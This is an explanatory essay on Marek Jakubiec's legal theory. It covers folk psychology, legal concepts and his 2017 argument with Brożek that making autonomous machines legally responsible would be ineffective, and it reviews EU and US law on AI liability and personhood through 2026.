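# Marek Jakubiec on the legal responsibility of autonomous machines

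## Marek Jakubiec's work on law and the mind

Marek Jakubiec is a legal theorist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland, who studies law using cognitive science, the study of how minds work through psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and other disciplines. Most of Jakubiec's writing concerns the ideas lawyers think with, such as justice, obligation or causation. Jakubiec also wrote an article about machines with Bartosz Brożek, a professor of law, philosopher and cognitive scientist. In *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, Brożek and Jakubiec (2017) argued that a legislature could declare machines legally responsible, but that the rule would fail in practice as long as people do not see a machine as the author of its actions.

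Jakubiec belongs to the university's Faculty of Law and Administration, and gave that affiliation in Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), *The black box problem revisited*, an article on opaque algorithms in legal decisions. Before the doctorate, Jakubiec led a research project on conceptual metaphor in law. Conceptual metaphor theory holds that people think about abstract things by borrowing patterns of thought from concrete ones. Jakubiec's hypothesis, in NCN's *Popularnonaukowy opis badań* (the popular summary of the project, from Poland's National Science Centre), was that the theory can describe much of how legal concepts arise, but cannot reconstruct all of it without modification. This was more modest than the view of some of the theory's followers in legal philosophy, who had announced a revolution. A Polish-language article from the same period, Jakubiec (2017), *Metaphors, law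 and artefacts*, applied the idea to the question of what kind of thing law is.

Jakubiec later wrote a book on the subject, *Metaforyczność prawa* ("The Metaphoricity of Law", 2022). Its central chapter examines "law", "causation", "crime", "intellectual property", "legal person", "justice" and the concepts of legal hierarchy. Jakubiec chose these to show that metaphor theory explains some legal concepts much better than others.

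All of this is an attempt to naturalise legal theory, which in the broad sense Jakubiec uses means taking the findings of the empirical sciences into account in theorising about law. For a theory of legal thinking, the relevant sciences are those of the mind. Jakubiec thinks legal theory cannot be fully naturalised.

### Why law keeps folk psychology

A legal rule prescribes conduct, but it also presupposes facts about the world. A ban on intentional killing, for example, presupposes that people have intentions. In *Folk Psychology and Law*, Jakubiec and Janik (2017) called the sum of these presuppositions the legal image of the world, and asked how it should relate to the scientific one. They took three possible answers from earlier work by Brożek. The radical answer is that legal knowledge is equivalent to some fragment of scientific knowledge. The moderate answer is that the two have a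 looser relation such as supervenience, which means roughly that nothing in the legal image could change without some change in the facts that science describes. The third answer is that no such relation exists, so law cannot be naturalised.

Folk psychology poses a problem for the radical answer. It is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, someone might say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers disagree about how people do this. People may be applying a theory of behaviour stored in the brain, or imagining themselves in the other person's place. David Lewis instead held that folk psychology consists of the commonplaces people accept about mental states, which together give words like "belief" their meaning.

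If folk psychology is a theory, it could be a bad one. Eliminativists, among them the philosophers Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich, held that it is, because it yields no good generalisations and other folk theories, such as folk physics, have also turned out badly. They concluded that a scientific account of the mind should not include beliefs and intentions. This looks important for criminal law because courts use these categories to classify defendants. The philosopher Katrina Sifferd, who defends the use of everyday psychology in criminal law, conceded that the law would face real problems if the eliminativists were right.

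Jakubiec and Janik denied even that. Their argument starts with what would justify discarding a term. Eliminativists would discard "belief" because it fails to refer to anything in the world. But whether a word refers depends on one's theory of reference. If "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what people say about beliefs, and nothing fits, then there are no beliefs. If it instead refers to whatever inner state prompts people to use the word, then there may well be beliefs, and people may just be wrong about what they are like. Philosophers have not settled which kind of theory is correct, so eliminativists cannot use failure to refer to justify discarding the term.

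The remaining test is usefulness, which depends on what a term is used for. A term is useless in science if it supports no generalisations, and in ordinary speech if it no longer helps people communicate. A term can fail the scientific test and still help people communicate, so an argument for removing "belief" from neuroscience does not by itself justify removing it from conversation or from a criminal code. Legal concepts serve to regulate behaviour, and "intent" is very useful for that. A judge interprets what the accused did, ascribes an intention (or finds that the accused could not have foreseen the consequences), and decides on responsibility accordingly. On this view, "intent" could keep its place in the law even if it denoted nothing.

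Jakubiec and Janik's argument depends on what people generally accept, whatever philosophers of mind conclude. They wrote that if most people came to accept eliminativism, changing the law to match would be justified, but that until then the law should build on the folk scheme of concepts. Much of the argument in the 2017 article on machines rests on the same idea.

The argument is a good reply to the eliminativist, but it passes too quickly over Sifferd's worry about accuracy. If everyday psychology is a poor guide to what goes on in people's heads, courts that rely on it may be doing a poor job of identifying the guilty. A concept can be easy to use and still sort people badly, which would surely count against its usefulness for law. Jakubiec and Janik left open which account of usefulness the law requires, though much depends on it. They also mostly set aside reduction, the alternative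 project of keeping words like "intent" but defining them in more basic terms, preferably those of neuroscience. They objected briefly that such a precise definition requires a natural kind (a grouping that exists in nature, as gold does), and that folk-psychological terms do not seem to pick out natural kinds. They thought the true relation between law and folk psychology was looser, possibly supervenience, and left the details for later work.

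### Legal concepts as mental representations

In *Legal Concepts as Mental Representations*, Jakubiec (2021) claims that a legal concept is a mental representation, something in the mind that stands for something else. This is the default view of concepts in cognitive science, but it is less familiar in legal philosophy because lawyers tend to look for concepts in statutes. Jakubiec distinguishes objects, the concepts that represent them, and the words that express those concepts, which are easily confused. "Law", "Gesetz", "diritto", "droit" and "prawo" are five words for one concept, so the concept cannot be identical with any of them. On this view, a statute book contains only words, and the concepts they express are in the minds of its readers.

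For a concrete concept the picture is easy to accept. People have seen cars, ridden in them and heard them go by. According to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of mental simulation, thinking about a car partly reactivates the brain areas that were at work during those encounters, and brain-imaging experiments support the theory. "Justice" is harder. Nobody has seen justice or bumped into it, and there is no object to point at when someone asks what the concept represents. Most of the concepts that hold a legal system together are of this second kind. (In the 2021 article "autonomous machine" appears among the concrete legal concepts, next to "vehicle", while legal personhood is abstract. One can look at a robot. Its legal status is another matter.)

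One old theory of how the mind represents justice is that all concepts are arbitrary inner symbols, which resemble what they stand for no more than the word "car" resembles a car. This seems to suit justice, since there is nothing for the symbol to resemble. But the theory faces what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would go from entry to entry without understanding any of them. Somewhere the symbols have to connect with something other than symbols, and perception and action are the obvious candidates.

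Jakubiec therefore prefers the rival answer, embodied cognition, on which concepts grow out of bodily experience. It explains abstract concepts through metaphor. In George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory, the mind transfers patterns of inference from a concrete domain to an abstract one. People speak of "breaking" the law as if it were a branch, and call one court "higher" than another as if rank were physical height. In *Metaphorical Simulation and Legal Reasoning*, Jakubiec (2023) treats such phrases as traces of an unconscious process in which the mind simulates the branch and uses that simulation to think about the law. Some abstract concepts depend less on metaphor. To think about a particular contract between Smith and Kowalski, people can draw on legal language and memories of people dealing with one another, whereas they need metaphor to think about "justice"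 or "intellectual property".

The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Mental simulation has considerable experimental support, although the introduction to *Metaforyczność prawa* also cites studies that undercut embodiment and others that report trouble replicating its results. Metaphor theory has weaker support, because much of the argument for it comes from the way people talk, which is only indirect evidence of what the brain is doing. "Breaking the law", for example, may once have been a live comparison and now be only an idiom. Jakubiec compromises by keeping the embodied view but accepting that some representations are arbitrary symbols and that language helps to build abstract concepts as well as express them.

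Jakubiec's legal test case comes from the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who in 1957 imagined a tribe with the word "tû-tû". Whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû, and whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification. The word can be removed without loss, leaving the rule that whoever eats the chief's food must undergo purification. Ross thought that legal terms such as "claim" work the same way, as a convenient link between facts (someone made a loan) and consequences (someone must repay it), with no meaning of their own. Jakubiec objects that Ross discusses concepts as though they were words. He is right, but this doesn't refute Ross's main point, because the shortened rule requires the same conduct as the long one, however the tribe's members think. The objection does establish that how people manage to think with such terms is a second subject to study, and deleting words from a rule gives no information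 about it.

The practical uses Jakubiec suggests are modest. Calling an author's rights "intellectual property" carries over patterns of thought from the ownership of physical things. Noticing this may help a lawyer see whose interests the legislator meant to put first, or argue against the metaphor on appeal. Jakubiec adds that the reasoning behind a metaphor is not right just because the metaphor is common.

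### The tension problem

A legal philosopher who turns to cognitive science for help soon finds that cognitive scientists disagree among themselves, and the dispute over symbols and embodiment is only one example. Jakubiec (2022), in *Between Legal Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, an article in the journal *Ratio Juris*, called the resulting difficulty the tension problem. It comes from holding three beliefs together:

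1. Legal philosophy should be naturalised.
2. Contemporary cognitive science is not a source of knowledge proper, and so cannot be the source from which to naturalise it.
3. Contemporary cognitive science is the best available source of knowledge about cognitive mechanisms.

Strictly speaking, these three beliefs are consistent, but they are hard to act on together. The first is that philosophers should consult the science of the mind, the second is that the existing science is inadequate for their purposes, and the third is that there is no better one. Jakubiec holds the second because, in his view, cognitive science has no single account of human cognition. It is a conglomerate of partly competing research programmes, and a philosopher who wants to build on it must first choose among them.

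One could avoid the problem by giving up any of the three. Those who deny that law can be naturalised drop the first, and enthusiasts for a cognitive revolution in law in effect drop the second. Jakubiec instead recommends caution, arguing that cognitive science bears on theories of legal concepts, but in a limited way. This advice is sensible but not quite a solution, because he does not say which findings are firm enough to use. In the 2021 article, he took the bolder position that where empirical and purely philosophical theories cover the same phenomenon, those based on experiments deserve preference. The two positions are compatible, but the preference for experimental theories is easier to apply when the experiments agree.

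### Terms for the debate about machines

The debate about machines depends on a few distinctions that everyday speech blurs. A *legal agent* is someone or something that the law can hold responsible for its own actions. A *legal patient* is someone or something that the law protects. A newborn child is a legal patient but not a legal agent, since the law protects newborns but does not punish them. A *legal person* is any bearer of legal rights or duties, and need not be human. Companies, for example, are legal persons. A robot that could own property would also be a legal person, but whether anyone could hold it responsible for an injury would still be an open question.

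An *autonomous machine* here means an artificial agent that responds in good time to changes in its surroundings, controls its own actions without another agent directly steering it, pursues goals, and runs continuously. The definition does not require consciousness or free will.

In 1910 the American jurist Roscoe Pound distinguished *law in books*, the rules as written, from *law in action*, the rules that people follow and officials enforce. A speed limit that all drivers ignore and police never enforce is law in books only. Jakubiec adds a third layer, "law in mind", for the concepts and mental processes without which neither of the others could exist. Legal history and doctrine are still necessary, because we can't learn how Roman lawyers shaped the concept of "obligation", or how a court will apply it, just from knowing how the brain processes it.

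Brożek and Jakubiec published their article on machines in a 2017 special issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. The issue was about whether the law should keep treating autonomous machines as tools or recognise them as legal agents or patients. Cars, aeroplanes, radio and the internet had all required new rules, and sometimes whole new branches of law, but the law had still treated them as tools used by people. Three of the issue's seven papers, including Brożek and Jakubiec's, dealt with the conditions for making a machine a legal agent.

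## The 2017 argument that machines cannot yet be legal agents

When Brożek and Jakubiec concluded that machines cannot be legal agents, they meant that a law making them so would have no effect. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A legislature can make anything a legal agent on paper, including an autonomous machine.
2. A rule becomes law in action only if the people subject to it can understand it.
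3. People understand responsibility through folk psychology. Holding something responsible makes sense to them only if they see it, or some human being behind it, as the author of an action.
4. A human being always stands behind a company but not behind an autonomous machine, so people would have to see the machine itself as the author.
5. At present, people do not see machines as the authors of their actions.
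6. Therefore, a law making autonomous machines responsible for their own actions would at present remain law in books.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 to 5 alone. Premise 1 distinguishes this position from the view that no law could make a machine responsible.

### Restrictivism

*Restrictivism* is the view that machines can never be legally responsible, however intelligent they become, because they lack properties such as free will or consciousness. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, put it as a syllogism: nothing that lacks certain characteristics can be legally responsible, machines lack those characteristics, so machines cannot be legally responsible.

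The best support for the first premise is that people do not blame someone who acted under a false belief or under force. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom Waltermann quotes, say the ordinary concept of moral responsibility requires both knowledge and control. A restrictivist can then argue that a machine always has an excuse, since it never understands what it is doing. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* contains a stronger version of the argument, on which robots cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires because they are products of engineering. On that version, making robots more intelligent would not make them morally responsible.

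Jaap Hage, a legal theorist at Maastricht University, replied in the same special issue that this rests on a misunderstanding of intentions and free will. On what Hage calls the realist view, they exist whether or not anyone experiences them. On the attributivist view, which Hage defends, they are things people ascribe to one another. When someone does something understandable and no outside force seems to have caused it, others assume the person acted intentionally. Hage argues that, according to science, a mental event as such cannot move a muscle. Brain states may do so, but then human actions belong to the same chain of physical causes as a machine's movements. If responsibility is also a matter of attribution, people could in theory attribute it to anything.

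Hage rejects the objection that people, unlike machines, deserve blame because they could have acted otherwise. His example is Claude, a driver who has an accident while his children quarrel in the back seat. Given every fact about Claude and his situation, together with the laws of nature, either only one outcome was possible or the outcome was random, and in neither case was it up to Claude. Lawyers say he could have avoided the accident because they count his general ability to drive and leave out the quarrelling children. But deciding which facts to leave out is already part of deciding whether he is responsible, so his capacity to do otherwise cannot be an independent reason to hold him responsible.

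This proves less than Hage needs. Claude has an ability to drive that someone who never learned lacks. Lawyers choose to treat that difference as relevant, but they do not invent it. A restrictivist could say that people likewise have a real ability to understand legal rules and that machines lack it. Hage also doubted that anyone explicitly holds the realist view, so his main target may be a position that careful restrictivists never took.

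Brożek and Jakubiec agreed with Hage that attributivism is more plausible, because it assumes less about what exists and fits better with what people do. In daily life, people assume without testing that a neighbour has "real" intentions, and give up the assumption only when they learn, for example, that someone coerced him.

### Permissivism and its limits

If intentions and free will are only attributed, it may seem that lawmakers can make anything a legal person, even a stone or a comet. This view is called *permissivism*, and it has good historical support. Legal systems have denied legal status to slaves, and New Zealand has granted it to the Whanganui River.

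In another of the issue's papers, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant treat legal personality as a fiction that a legal system adopts for its own purposes. The Bank for International Settlements, for example, is a company limited by shares, but an arbitral tribunal accepted it as a person under international law because the states that founded it had intended it to be one. Legal personality is also divisible, so a legislature could give a robot some rights and duties and withhold others.

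Some of these precedents, such as the Whanganui's status, offer little support for holding a non-human responsible. The main purpose of that status was to stop anyone from owning the river, which makes the river a legal patient. The medieval criminal trials of animals, which Waltermann mentions, are a closer match.

Neither Hage nor Bryson and her co-authors thought lawmakers should use this freedom carelessly. Hage argued that making a machine liable is justified if the consequences are good. He considered three possible benefits: changing the future behaviour of the agent held liable, changing the behaviour of others, and satisfying people who want wrongdoers to face consequences. The first depends on the machine. Liability would not change how a simple program behaves, although it might make the programmer more careful. A more sophisticated program could take its own liability into account,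 but Hage knew of no working system that did. The third benefit counts for little with machines, because most people do not believe that machines are real agents.

An earlier version of the paper, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (Hage, 2016), gave a "guardedly affirmative" answer to whether such liability is desirable. The published version left the question open and added that making programmers or users liable might work better.

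Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were more pessimistic and expected people to use robots to shield themselves from liability, as had happened with other new legal persons. A group of states once used the International Tin Council to try to corner the world tin market. The price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts, and its creditors failed to recover the money from the member states because their contracts were with the council alone. Robots could make this problem worse, since there might be no one directing them whom a court could pursue. A robot's creators could set up an account for it, but the account could run out of money, and it makes little sense to jail a robot. They therefore advised against making robots legal persons. Waltermann replies that a law could hold both the machine and a human liable, much as tort law already lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of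 several people who caused the same damage.

Brożek and Jakubiec considered these limits external to the question. Hage and Bryson's group ask whether making machines responsible would be a good idea. Neither finds anything in the concept of responsibility that excludes machines, so on their views nothing would rule it out if the consequences were good. Brożek and Jakubiec thought the first question was whether people could make sense of a responsible machine at all. In *Introduction to the special issue on machine law*, Brożek, Hage and Indurkhya (2017) drew the same contrast between objections about consequences and an objection that the law would be ineffective "for conceptual reasons".

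The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because whether a law would be effective is a question about its consequences, and Hage had already counted people's refusal to see machines as real agents among the reasons against holding them liable. Waltermann seems right to class the Brożek–Jakubiec argument as one about legal efficacy. Brożek and Jakubiec differ from Hage in treating this refusal as decisive rather than as one consideration among several.

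### Three ways of describing behaviour

To show why legal agency depends on folk psychology, Brożek and Jakubiec compared three ways of describing what people do: the folk-psychological, the scientific and the legal.

Folk psychology varies between cultures. In 1994 the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared newspaper explanations of mass murder. Chinese reporters at *The World Journal* pointed to the killer's circumstances: he had recently lost his job, his supervisor was his enemy, and there had just been a similar killing in Texas. American reporters at *The New York Times* wrote about the killer's character, including his short temper, threats and mental instability. Both groups condemned the crime.

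The scientific description is different again. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, moral judgements arrive automatically, as intuitions, and people usually reason about them afterwards to justify them. Culture trains these intuitions, mostly through unconscious imitation and practice. The model can therefore explain why Chinese and American reporters condemn the same act but account for it differently. But people cannot observe these processes in themselves while deciding whom to blame, so they can rely only on the folk vocabulary of beliefs, intentions and free will.

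The law uses the same vocabulary when it refers to acting knowingly, maliciously or with intent. To show what would happen without it, Brożek and Jakubiec imagined a country where the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism wins an election and removes every reference to mental states from the law. Offences are now defined by raised blood pressure in the prefrontal cortex and certain other parts of the brain, instead of by intention, recklessness or negligence. Self-defence is defined by raised levels of the hormone oxytocin. Brożek and Jakubiec argued that even if the science were flawless, nobody would understand the new law and the result would be chaos.

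This is a convincing case against the Solemn Party, but a law on machines would be much less radical. The party's code is useless because nobody can tell by looking whether the blood pressure in someone's basal ganglia has gone up. A rule that a delivery robot must pay for the damage it causes uses ordinary words, and most people would know what it required, even if they found it silly or unfair. Brożek and Jakubiec moved between understanding a rule and accepting it, and at one point wrote of "understanding and acceptance" together. Premise 2 is plausible for understanding, but their argument needs it to hold for acceptance too.

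The claim may be too strong even for understanding. The 2017 paper's example of a law that is hard to follow is tax law, for which people need specialised advisers. But states enforce tax law vigorously, and it is plainly law in action.

### Why company liability is no precedent

Courts already hold companies responsible, though hardly anyone thinks a company has free will. Brożek and Jakubiec argued that this doesn't justify treating machines the same way, because company liability is a practical "prosthesis" that helps the law compensate people faster and leaves the folk picture of action intact. If a patient catches an infection in hospital, it may be impossible to find the person who caused it, though it clearly happened through the hospital's work. A hospital can also usually pay more than a nurse can. But some person or group always caused the harm, even if no one can identify them.

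They found support for this in criminal law. German law does not allow criminal proceedings against a company. French and Polish law do, but only if someone identifies the individual who committed the act on the company's behalf. An autonomous machine, by definition, controls its own actions without another agent directly steering it. To hold it responsible, people would have to regard the machine itself as a real actor, with no individual acting on its behalf.

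Bryson, Diamantis and Grant relied on the same difference when they worried that a court would have no one to pursue behind a robot. But the evidence from criminal law does not easily apply to compensation. In the hospital case, the patient can be compensated although nobody has identified the person at fault. It is enough for people to believe that there was one. Somebody also designed, sold and switched on the machine. Brożek and Jakubiec wrote that a machine's actions would not be "directly" traceable to a human being, which leaves room for indirect tracing. If people are content with a vague sense that someone at the hospital made a mistake, they may be content to believe the same of someone at the robot company. Machine liability would then be another prosthesis, and premise 4 would fail for compensation even if it held for punishment.

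### Mr Y

The case for premise 5, that people do not see machines as authors of their actions, is mostly a thought experiment. Brożek and Jakubiec asked readers to imagine meeting Mr Y, an intelligent and likeable man who helps his friends, talks well and keeps his dignity when his hot-headed employer mistreats him. He turns out to be an android. His algorithms read faces, estimate other people's emotions, imitate pain and sorrow, and hide that he plays chess far better than any of his friends.

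Brożek and Jakubiec believed that most people would now treat Mr Y differently. He feels no pain, so people would have no reason to sympathise when his boss is cruel. His friends would have no reason to be grateful for his help, because he gave up nothing to provide it. He would be no more to blame for his actions than a falling stone that injures a passer-by. They concluded that people would not see other autonomous machines as agents either, since those machines resemble human beings even less than Mr Y does.

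Brożek and Jakubiec considered the objection that if people see intentions in a moving circle, they will surely see them in a robot. The objection draws on a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who found that people readily describe the movement of simple geometrical shapes as intentional action. They answered that this tendency has limits, because nobody goes on ascribing goals and beliefs to circles once the episode is over.

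That is true of circles, but people have more reason to keep using folk psychology on machines. Hage, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pointed out that ascribing goals and knowledge to a self-driving car is often the best way to predict what it will do. For example, someone might explain a detour by saying that the car is heading for a certain address and knows the road is closed. People who live with such machines could think about them this way every day. But they could do so without ever blaming the car, so Hage's point weakens the reply to Heider and Simmel but doesn't establish that people would hold machines responsible.

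Brożek and Jakubiec also cited a 2006 study by Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz, which suggested that as children grow older, they become less inclined to see robots as animate. Brożek and Jakubiec took this as a sign that growing up in a culture teaches people not to regard robots as intentional agents.

Later work partly supports them. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 American children aged four to eleven about the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and a small humanoid robot called Nao. Older children attributed fewer experiences and less of a mind to all three. The children also heard about machines doing harm. When told that Nao had hurt someone's toe, only 7% thought it had done so on purpose, but 82% thought it could have chosen not to. Older children were less likely to think it had this choice, and only those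 under ten were reliably more likely to think so than not.

Other studies complicate the trend. In *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, three-year-olds were more likely to ascribe biological properties to a robot than five-year-olds and adults, who did not do so. But after interacting with the robot, the five-year-olds were more likely to say it could perceive things, as were the adults to a smaller extent. Evidently, people can stop thinking of a robot as alive and still think it can perceive.

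*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* reports no decline with age. Children ascribed about as much agency to a chatbot, SmartBot, as to a human, Ms Shelby, but thought the chatbot much less able to experience things. Its authors suggest that generative AI, which has no physical presence, may weaken or delay the usual decline. If so, Okita and Schwartz's finding about robots may be a poor guide to what today's children will think of chatbots as adults.

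### Problems within the argument

The SmartBot result also points to a weakness in the case of Mr Y. The children separated the ability to decide from the ability to feel, whereas the story conflates them. Sympathy is a response to someone who can suffer, so Mr Y's lack of feeling bears mainly on whether he is a moral patient, rather than on whether he is an agent who should answer for injuring someone. A friend who stopped pitying Mr Y could still hold him to his promises.

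Brożek and Jakubiec denied that the capacity to feel is the only basis for ascribing responsibility. They distinguished their view from the utilitarian argument that machines cannot be responsible because no punishment could hurt them. They held that feeling matters because it is one part of how people ordinarily understand an agent. But when Mr Y's friends learn the truth, the main change is that they stop believing he has feelings.

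The authors also stipulate that Mr Y feels nothing and is "a purely deterministic device". Someone who met such an android would not know for certain that it felt nothing, so a reader who withdraws sympathy may only be accepting the stipulation. The claim about how most people would react is a guess unsupported by any survey. Waltermann has the opposite intuition and calls the effectiveness of such laws an unanswered empirical question. Later experiments about blaming machines have some bearing on it.

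A more basic difficulty is that Mr Y's friends in effect apply a metaphysical test, which he fails. Brożek and Jakubiec rejected restrictivism because it makes responsibility depend on metaphysical facts, such as whether someone really has free will, and they said that people run no special tests for such things. But Mr Y behaves exactly as he did before, and he loses his standing because of the discovery of what they call his "real nature". If Hage is right, the same test would be awkward for human beings, whose behaviour may be just as determined.

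Brożek and Jakubiec have a good reply to this. They described their claim as "descriptive and conceptual", not normative. It requires only that Mr Y's real nature matters to his friends, whether or not the friends are right to think it matters. Restrictivism could be bad philosophy and still accurately describe how ordinary people think, and a law has to work among ordinary people.

This makes the position consistent, but it also makes premise 5 a prediction about public opinion. It may be a conceptual truth that people ascribe responsibility through folk psychology, but we would have to ask people to find out whether folk psychology extends to machines. Their answers could differ between countries, given what Morris and Peng found.

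Brożek and Jakubiec pointed out that people once treated animals, rivers and volcanoes as actors in social life. They allowed that robots might one day become full moral and legal agents, but thought this would take a long time. On Haidt's account, though, people acquire their moral intuitions by taking part in the practices of their culture, and law is one of those practices. Waltermann suspects that laws on machine responsibility could become effective partly for this reason. If courts began to hold machines responsible, people might over time come to see them as responsible.

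## Electronic personhood and the disputed premises

On 16 February 2017, six months before Brożek and Jakubiec published their article, the European Parliament (2017) passed a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider giving robots a legal status of their own "in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Brożek and Jakubiec ruled out such a status in their article.

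The resolution was a non-binding request, and electronic personhood was the last of its six options. Under the others, producers or owners might have to buy insurance, as motorists do. A fund might compensate victims where no insurance applied, and manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into it might get limited liability in return. Each robot might have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund. None of these measures required the robot to be a person, and Parliament added that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Parliament proposed that an electronic person pay compensation, but did not propose punishing it.

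The main argument for electronic persons was that responsibility becomes hard to divide when a robot learns. Parliament thought a trainer's share of liability should grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, but warned against confusing skills that come from training with those the robot acquires by itself. If a self-taught skill causes an accident, the victim may face a designer, a trainer and an owner who blame one another. An electronic person would give the victim a single defendant. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who wrote the report behind the resolution, compared the status to that of a company, which can do business, limit its liability, and sue or be sued, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*.

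In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories that April. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of them. The signatories thought the proposal owed too much to science fiction, because human beings could still be held liable for what robots do. They also objected to each possible legal model for a robot's status. The natural person model might give robots human rights, and the company model "implies the existence of natural persons behind it to represent it", in the translation published by UP' Magazine.

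The objection about companies is nearly the same as Brożek and Jakubiec's, but it is in tension with the letter's main point. The objection is that no human being stands behind a robot in the way that people stand behind a company, while the signatories' main point is that there are always human beings who can answer for the robot. Both can be true, since a manufacturer can be liable for a robot it does not direct, but then the difference between robots and companies matters less.

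The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic personhood. Its expert group on liability advised in November 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, and Parliament then changed its position. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament conceded that it might be impossible to trace a harmful action by an AI system to a specific human decision. It proposed holding the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable anyway, much as car owners are. Some lawyers disagreed. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, criticised Parliament's refusal to grant AI legal personality, and Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the expert group for excluding electronic personhood altogether.

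### The law in December 2026

The EU has kept liability with people and companies. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were still divided over whether to revive such rules. One member, Brando Benifei, spoke with Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies that may contribute to one AI system.

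The main new instrument is the Product Liability Directive of 2024. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, reports that only about a third of EU countries had draft bills in June.

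Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products whether or not they were at fault, and the legal blog Inside Privacy notes that AI and other software now count as products. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, explains that under the directive a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear its agent's losses.

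Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance, starting with Idaho in 2022. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising the legal personhood of AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals and astronomical objects. Brożek and Jakubiec had used a stone, a river and a comet as examples of what a permissivist could turn into a legal person, and Utah's list covers all three. The statutes support Brożek and Jakubiec's first premise, since a state would not need to forbid something the law could not do. But neither statute stops the state from requiring a robot's owner to insure it.

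### Whether liability needs belief in the machine's agency

Even if people do not see machines as authoring their actions, it's not obvious that a duty to pay requires authorship. Under strict liability, which the 2017 resolution considered for robots, the victim has to prove only that the robot's harmful functioning caused damage. A court can establish this without asking what the robot intended.

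Suppose a delivery robot swerves to avoid a dog and knocks over a passer-by, whose broken wrist costs her €10,000 in lost wages and medical bills.

Under producer liability, she would sue the manufacturer. She would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone had been careless. The new directive's presumptions make this easier to prove. But if the robot was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, she would have to look for a careless operator instead, and there might not be one.

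If the robot were an electronic person, she would look up its registration number and claim against its fund. With strict liability, she might win even if the robot had no defect, but the fund might be too small. If it held €6,000, and the manufacturer and owner had limited liability, she would bear the other €4,000 herself. The Commission's expert group raised this problem about self-driving cars. Somebody has to fund the car. If they provide too little, victims will try to recover the rest from whoever benefits from the car. If they provide as much as ordinary insurance would pay, making the car a person makes no practical difference.

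In a criminal case, the prosecutor could charge the operator with negligence, and the robot's status would not matter. To convict the robot itself, the court would have to find it at fault, for instance for hurting the woman on purpose or ignoring a risk it knew about. A conviction also expresses blame, so if hardly anyone believes the robot is to blame, it is hard to see what convicting it would achieve.

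The argument in the 2017 article is therefore much stronger for punishment than for compensation. Brożek and Jakubiec could reply that a robot with a fund is not responsible in their sense. They wrote that a responsible machine would have to be "a real actor", and a robot whose owner fills its fund looks more like what they called a "mere legal facade". This reply is fair, but it greatly narrows their conclusion. Parliament had asked about robots that compensate for the damage they cause, and a facade can do that. Such a law would also not remain law in books, because a court that orders the fund to pay €6,000 is enforcing it.

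They might also object that people could not understand a rule addressed to a robot, but the rule would mostly be addressed to people. Owners would have to register their robots and pay into the fund, and victims would need to know where to claim. This is no harder to understand than car insurance. People might still dislike the arrangement, especially if companies used it to avoid paying, and might vote to repeal it. But that would be an objection about consequences, the kind Brożek and Jakubiec set aside as external to the question.

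The same objection applies to the case for electronic personhood. If a fund can compensate the victim without anyone believing in the robot's agency, it can also do so without the robot being a person, so supporters need some other reason to grant that status.

Jankowska-Prochot (2025), in *Wybrane zagadnienia z zakresu usankcjonowania odpowiedzialności karnej autonomicznych robotów*, a Polish article on the criminal liability of autonomous robots, argues that robots that learn can break the law in ways no human could foresee or prevent. Polish criminal law recognises only human offenders, so these acts go unpunished. Jankowska-Prochot proposes a separate statute that would treat such robots as non-human subjects of law, with a status close to that of a legal person. Courts could order compensation, confiscate the proceeds of an offence, or require a robot to behave differently, which in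 practice would mean loading new instructions into it. A robot vacuum cleaner would not qualify, because it cannot learn or change its behaviour by itself.

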